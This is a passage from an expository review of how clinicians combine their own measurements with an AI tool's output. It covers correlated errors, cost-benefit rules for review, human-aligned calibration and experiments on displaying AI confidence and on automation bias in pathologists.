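At a correlation of 0.5, combining the cardiologist's measurement with the tool's can lower the standard deviation only from 4.0 to 3.9. A cardiologist who wrongly assumes independence, as radiologists did in an experiment covered later, would give the tool a weight of 0.69 and believe that the result has a standard deviation of 3.3. The true figure is 4.02, slightly worse than the tool alone, and a supposed 95% range would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

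The combined value in the last row lies outside the two measurements because their errors are so closely correlated. Both values are probably off in the same direction, with the less precise one further off, so the best guess lies beyond the more precise one. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) gives a similar example, in which 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, with a correlation of 0.875, combine to 98. A clinician should not try this with a rough guess at the correlation. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) warns that the result is sensitive to the assumed errors and correlations, and that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible. Using the tool's value alone would be almost as good here.

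A department can roughly estimate the correlation between the reader's and the software's errors without reference values. The denominator in both formulas is the variance of the gap between the two measurements. With standard deviations of 6 and 4, the gaps should have a standard deviation of 7.2 points if the errors are independent and 5.3 if their correlation is 0.5. If readers and software agree more closely than they would with independent errors, they probably share errors. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the two standard deviations, and it can't detect a bias that affects every scan.

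The weights also depend on the tool's stated error being correct. The standard deviation from Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues' network was a little over half its proper size. If the tool's stated standard deviation is 4 but should be 7, the correct weight on its value, assuming independent errors, falls from 0.69 to 0.42, and the best combined estimate falls from 55.5% to 53.4%. A cardiologist who trusts the 4 will think the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 3.3. It is actually 5.2, and the correct weights would have reduced it to 4.6.

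When the gap is very large, the cardiologist should check the outlines to find out which value is wrong, rather than average the two. If the cardiologist had measured 33%, the tool's 58% would be 25 points away, about three and a half times the expected spread for independent errors. Either the tool or the cardiologist has probably made a blunder, such as tracing the wrong structure, and the weighted average of about 50% would be a poor estimate in either case. *Practical Statistics* (2017) also advises against combining such discrepant results, and suggests that someone may have turned off the detector between runs.

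### When a check is worth its cost

If a full manual measurement adds so little precision, the main reason to review is to catch blunders. Factories faced the same question about incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule from the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of missing a defect, and otherwise inspect none. In Deming's example, testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. Even when full inspection isn't worthwhile, a buyer has to sample enough parts to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable.

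Deming's inspector finds every defect and never damages a good part. A person reviewing a measurement may miss an error or change a correct value to a wrong one. Review is then worthwhile if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the chance that the value contains a harmful error, d is the chance that the reviewer finds and fixes it, and L is the harm from leaving it in. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, f is the chance that the reviewer makes a correct value wrong, and M is the harm from that mistake.

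Suppose a harmful error, whether from the software or the reviewer, is as bad as losing 200 minutes of a cardiologist's time. A review takes two minutes, fixes three quarters of harmful errors and spoils 2% of correct values. Harmful errors affect 3% of all scans, but 11% of those in the fifth selected using the tool's confidence scores.

| Scans reviewed | Chance of harmful error | Gain from fixes | Review time | Loss from spoiled values | Net gain per scan |
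|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 4.5 min | 2.0 min | 3.9 min | −1.4 min |
| Low-confidence fifth | 11% | 16.5 min | 2.0 min | 3.6 min | +10.9 min |
| The rest | 1% | 1.5 min | 2.0 min | 4.0 min | −4.5 min |

Reviewing every scan does harm in this example, although it would seem worthwhile if we ignored the values that reviewers spoil. The break-even error rate is 3.9%, but it would be 1.3% if reviewers never spoiled anything. Confidence scores make review worthwhile by separating scans with an expected error rate above break-even from those below it. Some departments use routing schemes based on this idea.

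Doctors have long used a rule of the same form to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the test's sensitivity replaces d and its false-positive rate replaces f. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. One study gave clinicians hypothetical cases of tuberculosis in people with HIV and worked out the thresholds from their choices. For a stable hospital patient, a rapid test became worthwhile once the chance of disease reached 8.2%. For an unstable patient, the threshold for the same test was 0.08%. A single confidence cut-off for every patient is therefore hard to defend. The basic formula also leaves out the cost of the test itself, so testing can be a poor choice just above the threshold, as de Rooij and colleagues note.

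Reviewers also choose how long to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who gains less from each extra unit of checking, since the obvious errors turn up first. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the harmful errors in the first minute, half of the remainder in the second, and so on, and ignore spoiled values. If missing an error is as bad as losing 200 minutes, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.72%. That takes 2.8 minutes if the tool makes harmful errors on 5% of scans, and 28 seconds if a new version makes them on only 1%. The new version therefore saves the reviewer time but leaves the final record no more accurate than before.

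A short check is not always a sign of automation bias, since this reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. The conclusion does depend on who bears the harm from errors. If a cardiologist feels only a quarter of the harm that an error does to the hospital and its patients, they will stop checking when the chance of a remaining error is 2.9%. Huang and colleagues show that small differences in checking ability can also cause an abrupt switch from checked to unchecked use of the tool. In their model, access to AI can then make some workers less valuable to their employer even though each worker chooses rationally. The model is somewhat too favourable to checking because it assumes that workers never spoil correct output.

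### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

To apply the cost rule, the cardiologist needs the chance that this particular result is wrong. A calibrated tool gives the average chance of error for all results with the same confidence score, but the cardiologist usually knows more, such as the patient's symptoms or an irregular heartbeat during the scan. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) showed that this private knowledge can make even perfectly calibrated confidence hard to use.

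In this theory, the user makes yes/no decisions and is rational if higher confidence, whether the tool's or their own, never makes them less willing to say yes. In the example below, a cardiologist must decide whether each of 200 hearts has a reduced ejection fraction, and "confidence" means confidence that the ejection fraction is reduced.

| Tool's confidence | Cardiologist's own confidence | Scans | Actually reduced |
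|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Low | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 70% | High | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 80% | Low | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 80% | High | 80 | 72 (90%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, since the value is reduced in 70 of the 100 hearts it scores at 70% and in 80 of the 100 it scores at 80%. The cardiologist's confidence is informative too. The value is reduced in 86% of the hearts rated with high confidence and 54% of those rated with low confidence. But when the cardiologist's confidence is low, a reduced value is less likely if the tool's score is higher. This could happen if the cardiologist can see an image artefact that raises the tool's score.

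If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to say "reduced" except when the tool gives 80% and the cardiologist is doubtful, which results in 46 mistakes. No rational user in the paper's sense would follow this policy, because it means accepting the tool's 70% but rejecting its 80% when equally doubtful. Such a user does best by saying "reduced" every time, which results in 50 mistakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations of this kind, but their theorem doesn't establish how common they are in hospitals or how much harm they do.

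Their remedy is a condition called human alignment. Take any two groups of cases. If the tool's confidence and the user's confidence are both at least as high in the second group as in the first, then the outcome must be at least as frequent in the second group. In symbols, where h is the user's confidence and b the tool's:

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

This condition fails in the "low" rows of the table, where the frequency falls from 60% to 40% as the tool's score rises. When the condition holds, some rational policy is also the best policy. When it holds approximately, the possible loss is proportional to the size of the violations.

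A developer can satisfy the condition by calibrating the tool separately for each level of the user's own confidence. The scores for doubtful cardiologists would change from 70% and 80% to 60% and 40%, and those for confident ones to 80% and 90%. Each score would then equal the observed frequency of the outcome at that level of confidence. A higher score would therefore always mean a more frequent outcome, whatever the user's confidence, which is enough for alignment. The cardiologist can say "reduced" whenever the score is above 50% and will make 46 mistakes, the minimum possible.

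This is a form of group-wise calibration, but it also moves much of the work of combining the two opinions from the person to the software. The user has to state a confidence before seeing the output, and the software then uses it to calculate the score. A user who doesn't realise this may count their own doubt twice, once in the score and again when deciding whether to believe it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People with the tool's help did better than the tool alone only on cities, where alignment was best. The researchers acknowledge that alignment may not be the reason, because the tasks differ in many other ways, so they ran an experiment.

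### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recruited 703 people online. Of these, 401 played in one of four groups of about 100, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibration. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated a confidence that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. Players earned £0.12 for each point they won.

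Three groups had the same, perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers changed its alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw samples that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. The third saw samples biased the other way, so if the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, players tended to see too few red ones. This evidence misled them in just the cases where they needed it to correct the AI. The fourth group saw the same kind of misleading samples, but its AI had been recalibrated within four levels of player confidence.

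| Group | Largest alignment error | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| Misleading sample | 0.20 | 0.0069 |
| Misleading sample, recalibrated AI | 0.12 | 0.0024 |

The main outcome was how often a player's final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. Among players whose first guess was wrong, this rate was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two well-aligned groups than in the misleading-sample group. Among those whose first guess was right, it was 1 or 2 points lower in the well-aligned groups. Recalibration raised both rates by about 2 points. There was strong evidence that it helped players keep a right answer, but weak evidence (odds of about 2.6 to 1) that it helped them correct a wrong one.

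The 2-point gain is a better guide to what a developer could achieve than the 15-point difference, which compares people who saw different evidence and so mixes the effect of alignment with that of misleading samples. Recalibration changed only the AI's score, not the evidence. It cut the average alignment error by two thirds, but decisions improved only slightly. The researchers expect finer recalibration with more data to have a larger effect, but they haven't tested this.

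The researchers also calculated the best result a rational player could have achieved in each group, and it hardly differed between groups. The limit in the theorem therefore does not explain why the misleading-sample group did worse. Players fell short of that limit for some other reason, perhaps because good alignment makes a sensible policy easier to find.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives this explanation some support. With four levels of personal confidence and 13 AI scores, a user without alignment has to learn 52 combinations separately. With alignment, the user needs to learn only four cut-offs on the AI's score, one for each confidence level. On the card-game data, learning programs that assumed such cut-offs made fewer serious mistakes than a program that learned every combination separately.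 However, the programs learned from the outcome of every case, and a cardiologist seldom finds out the true ejection fraction.

People's private confidence can also shift once they start using a tool. In the experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Those who practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time but showed cautious probabilities made less extreme and better calibrated judgements when they later worked alone. Those who practised with well-calibrated, and therefore more certain, probabilities from the same AI did not. If "very confident" means something different after a month with the tool, a developer who calibrated the tool separately for each level of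 user confidence will have to recalibrate it.

A card game leaves out most of what makes a measurement hard to review. Players had no image to inspect and no outline to correct, and the AI never made a gross error that a trained person could catch. They learned the result after every round, and a mistake cost them pennies. The outcome was either red or black, whereas an ejection fraction can be wrong by two points or by twenty. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think the theory could extend to such values, but they have proved it only for yes/no outcomes. The game also required players to state their confidence before they saw the AI's figure, and AutoEF does not.

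## Laboratory experiments on showing confidence

The card game tested one theory about how confidence should be calibrated. Most other laboratory experiments examine the simpler question of whether people decide better when they can see how likely the tool is to be right on each case.

In an early aviation experiment, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) put 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

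An earlier simulator experiment shows why pilots need to know when to disregard such an aid. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches with no aid, a status display or a command display. Accurate information improved their handling of the ice, but inaccurate information made it worse than with no aid, particularly when they used command displays.

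Unlike most participants in later experiments, McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were experts at the task and had independent evidence, from the aircraft's behaviour, about whether the aid was right.

### Reliance changes more than accuracy

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, the students saw an aid's calibrated confidence that the image contained a target, shown as a number and a coloured bar. On clear images, students on average reported a target in 8.2 of 24 images at 25% confidence, 12.5 at 50% and 18.4 at 75%.

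Students also gave more false alarms, reporting a target in 63% of the empty images marked 75%, compared with 36% of empty images when they had no aid. A rational observer would do the same, though Spain and Bliss liken this to automation bias. If three images in four contain a target, someone unsure what they saw should usually answer yes, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The aid's description also affected students' answers, which is harder to justify. On poor images marked 50%, they reported 15.7 targets when told the aid was highly advanced and 12.8 when told it was obsolete.

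Following confidence more closely does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 online workers eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, the workers made a prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Workers who did not see this figure chose the model about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw it chose the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to choose without seeing its prediction, but their final accuracy was no better.

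Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers and the model found the same cases hard. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When a low score persuaded workers to keep their own answer, that answer was usually slightly worse than the model's doubtful one. At high confidence, the workers and the model already agreed on most cases, so there was little to gain from switching to the model's answer.

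The same limit applies to any tool. If a user replaces some of the tool's answers with their own, then

change in accuracy = q × (h − t)

Here q is the share of all cases in which the user does this, and h and t are the user's and the tool's accuracy on those cases. Tool C in the first section was right on 90 of 100 scans, including 18 of the 25 with low confidence. If a cardiologist takes over those 25, the total falls to 87 if they get 15 right and rises to 94 if they get 22 right. The confidence score shows where the tool is weak, but not whether the user is better there. Users can do even better if they know which of the 25 they have read well. Human-aligned calibration is meant to use this private knowledge.

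Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model by hiding marital status, the most important fact, from it. This didn't significantly change how often workers chose the model, and showing the model's confidence still didn't improve their decisions. However, without that fact the model's accuracy on a separate test set fell only from 84% to 83%, so the workers had gained little advantage.

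Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their experiment, 27 master's students had to choose the missing panel of a pattern in visual puzzles. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or a heatmap.

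| Stage | Accuracy | Students' confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations raised only the students' confidence. The students had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but it was right on only about half the puzzles analysed, so they wasted less good advice than their 49.8% accuracy suggests. The 76% is an average for two models, which had scored 87.9% and 62.5%, and each block of puzzles stopped after four disagreements between student and model. After seeing the AI's answer, students were right on 65% of the puzzles where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. These figures average out at about 50% only if the AI was right on roughly half the puzzles.

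In a second experiment, 100 students did similar puzzles with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Their accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Students who saw a probability for every possible answer were the most accurate, but with 20 students per group, the differences between the forms of help were not significant.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the software had automatically accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Most of the gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. Students who saw the probabilities accepted 76% of these, while the automatic rule would have accepted 95%. The calculation reuses those students' answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

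### A tool's record and its stated confidence

Users also judge a tool by its past performance. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The researchers varied the model's confidence (50–80% or 80–100%), its stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and its actual accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%). Participants learned this actual accuracy before they did another 20 cases.

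Before that feedback, higher confidence raised participants' estimates of the chance that the model was right, by about 7 percentage points in the groups with the less accurate model. Higher confidence did not reliably affect how often they switched to the model's answer. In the same groups, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 points. After the feedback, the model's observed accuracy generally affected both switching and reported trust more than its confidence did.

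The weak effect of confidence on switching that Rechkemmer and Yin found seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, but a difference in design may explain this. Each participant in Zhang and colleagues' experiment saw scores from 50% to 100%, while each of Rechkemmer and Yin's saw only the upper or lower part of that range and so had less variation in confidence to respond to.

A record of 20 cases is also a weak basis for trust. A tool that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or less in about one in five batches of 20 cases, and 90% or more in another one in five. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

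Past performance also mattered in a more realistic contest. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of question, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team had muted it. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, although they muted at the best moment in only 9% of cases.

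In the other type, the players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's answers were right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not find such a large gain. The players had knowledge that the AIs lacked, and they often recognised when they didn't know the answer. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident, and they took an AI's answer in 96% of those cases.

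Confidence scores contributed little to this success. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0% and confidence scores for 2.2%. Decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because different agents' scores were not on the same scale. In one case, an AI gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while its teammate gave the right one with 87%. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time.

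### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested miscalibrated AI confidence. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and the groups differed only in its average stated confidence.

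| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was 10 points above or below the tool's actual accuracy, participants' accuracy improved by about 5 points less than it could have. Most thought the confidence was appropriate, which is understandable because a 10-point mismatch is hard to see in a short series. If a tool shows 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 84 cases with known answers.

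Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people, telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback on every practice case. About three quarters now recognised the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. Those using the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, so their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Warning people that a tool is overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for correcting its confidence scores.

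*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports a similar advantage for calibration. Its 130 participants monitored image-sorting software and performed better when the software's confidence roughly tracked its accuracy than when its confidence was always high.

Calibrated confidence scores may not always lead to the most accurate decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight, because the overstated confidence leads them to rely on it more. It would do harm where people already follow the tool too readily.

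Nizri and colleagues' experiments used forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 9 points to 1, but people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely only after a further adjustment. This adjustment is based on a theory from behavioural economics that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers' formula therefore displays a calibrated 80% as 94%, so that it feels like 80%. Neither method changed reported trust. The experiments measured how closely people followed the forecasts, not how well they decided. On a medical tool, a displayed 94% would also mislead anyone who took it literally, including a department that used it to choose scans for review.

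Calibration on average also helps little if a tool expresses doubt in the wrong cases. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people to judge recorded moves from a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place but can't see the board. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to about half of the messages for wrong moves. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

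No real tool could match this, because the researchers used the answer key to decide where the AI should express doubt. When the expressions of doubt were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, participants made no better decisions. That uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones in the study. Participants did notice the doubt, rating how confident the AI sounded at 57 out of 100 when it was based on the model's uncertainty and 59 when it was based on the answer key, compared with 86 for the usual messages.

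### Percentages, words and other formats

In the largest comparison of formats, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one answer from a chatbot. Some saw no indicator. Others saw a label of high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the answer's sources, or sources with confidence expressed in words. The indicators made only small differences to ratings such as trust and perceived accuracy, and these differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants rated a single answer and did not have to act on it, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance over many cases.

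The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to.

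In research summarised in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), people often found verbal expressions of uncertainty more natural than numbers, though numbers were less ambiguous. People still agree fairly well on what some phrases mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five, from "very likely" through "possible" to "very unlikely", whose numerical meanings overlap enough across studies to form a standard scale.

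More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or a heatmap that coloured uncertain words red. The heatmap increased agreement with the AI. The other two formats did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did less checking of their own, such as searching the web. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. A measurement tool that colours the uncertain parts of an organ's outline uses a similar design, so its developer should test whether users check those parts or feel reassured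 by the rest.

Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations on a second task, logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who saw a probability for each answer did about the same, at 47.0%. Students who read the AI's written explanation got 72.5%. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on these questions, so the probabilities were of little use for judging which answers were right. The visual puzzles and the logic questions also used different models, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the format.

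A separate explanation of the uncertainty may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor their reported reliance on the AI.

None of these experiments asked people to use an error range around a measured number. Only McGuirl and Sarter's display showed how confidence changed over time, and they compared it with a fixed reliability figure, not with another way of showing the same changes. These experiments therefore provide little direct evidence for choosing between "59% ± 6%", a range from 47% to 71%, and a label such as "low confidence".

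### From volunteers to professionals

Experiments most consistently find that people follow a tool more readily when it shows higher confidence. This held for radar images, incomes and city photographs, although Rechkemmer and Yin found no reliable effect on how often people switched to the tool's answer. Showing higher confidence has much less effect on how much people say they trust the tool. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, reported trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, and Rechkemmer and Yin also found that confidence had no effect on it.

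Whether showing confidence improves accuracy depends largely on what it is compared with. Li and colleagues and the image-sorting experiment compared calibrated confidence with miscalibrated confidence, and both found that accuracy was better with calibrated confidence. Zhang and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, and Villavicencio and colleagues compared showing confidence with not showing it, and found no reliable improvement. The evidence that miscalibrated confidence does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that calibrated confidence helps.

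The lack of benefit is also the result least likely to apply to professionals. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on 54% of the first 20 cases before they saw the model's answer, barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' workers had 20 practice cases, and earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. People like these have little knowledge to add when the tool's confidence is low. A cardiologist may have much more, as the pilots and trivia players did, but only a test on the cardiologist's own work can show whether that knowledge helps with low-confidence scans.

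Laboratory tasks may also make people more alert than they would be at work. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong on a quarter to half of cases, so participants were often reminded that it could fail. A radiologist whose tool makes a serious error on one scan in 50 has few such reminders.

Miscalibration, by contrast, is as hard for experts to notice as it is for volunteers. Zhang and colleagues told their participants the right answer after every case, but cardiologists seldom learn it in routine work.

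## Experiments in which professionals were given wrong output

Professionals know their task better than volunteers do, so they may be better at spotting a tool's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the tumour-cell percentage in 20 image patches. Fifteen had more than 15 years' experience. The participants first worked alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same patches with an AI estimate and a display of the cells the software had detected. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran on half of the patches.

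The tool produced the errors itself. The researchers had trained the software on one set of breast-cancer images and took the patches from three sets, one of which showed bowel cancer. About half of the results were highly accurate, and the rest were well above or below the reference value.

### Correct estimates overturned

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Overestimates are usually more harmful, because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 moved across the 25% line to the side the AI's estimate was on. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. The study counts those 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, as automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review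 that found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, many of which could not have gone wrong in this way because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The rate among the estimates that were at risk must be higher than 7%.

The AI probably did not cause all 38 changes. The pathologists all worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second, and none repeated the task unaided. Their average unaided error was about 14 percentage points, so a pathologist who first said 30% might well say 22% two weeks later without AI. Some of the 29 improvements may also be due to chance, and the difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance too.

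The AI also brought the estimates closer to the reference value on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Practice may account for part of this improvement. A tool can reduce the average error and still move some estimates across a threshold. If the true value is 40%, moving an estimate from 60% to 45% is a large improvement that doesn't cross the threshold, while moving one from 27% to 23% on another patch changes whether the sample qualifies for sequencing.

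Time pressure did not make overturned answers more common, with 19 among the 280 estimates made under a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, with 19 widely scattered errors in each group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

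### Weight of advice

Counting overturned answers ignores every change that doesn't cross the threshold. Researchers who study advice therefore use a continuous measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the tool outputs 20%. A final answer of 30% gives (30 − 40) / (20 − 40) = 0.5, so the pathologist has moved halfway to the tool's value. The table's last column shows a normalised version, which divides the size of the move by the sum of that size and the remaining distance to the tool's value.

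| Final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% (full adoption) | 1 | 1 |
| 15% (past the tool's value) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 45% (away from the tool's value) | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The basic formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because it divides by zero. When the two are close, it can give extreme weights. If the pathologist first says 21%, sees advice of 20% and settles on 25%, the weight is −4. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This stops extreme values from distorting the average, but it hides which people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

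The normalised version always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction, so a pathologist who moves away from the tool seems to rely on it slightly. If the first answer and the advice are the same, any change scores 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used this version and found an average of 0.51. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

On the normalised measure, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 from each band of experience to the next, across four bands running from under 5 years to over 15. This implies a difference of 0.18 between the least and the most experienced, although only two people had under 5 years' experience. People who had been more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less. Lower reliance isn't necessarily better, since an experienced pathologist who discounts the tool will also discount its good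 estimates.

### When moving towards the tool is a bias

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's value. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's value had a weight of 0.44. They take the positive weight on the AI's value as evidence of anchoring, but someone who combined the two values sensibly would also give the AI's value a positive weight. If the person and the tool are equally precise, the best weight for each is one half, even if they share some errors. The AI's value was closer to the reference than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so a weight of 0.44 was not obviously too high.

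The regression can also produce a positive weight when the AI has no influence. The first estimate and the AI's value are both imperfect measurements of the same patch, so together they predict a second unaided estimate better than either alone. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across patches, and the AI and each of the pathologist's two estimates have independent errors of 15 points. The regression would give the AI a weight of 0.42 even if the pathologist never saw its value. Real pathologists probably repeat some of their own errors, which would make this effect smaller. The countdown probably made first estimates noisier, which could explain some of the rise in the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure.

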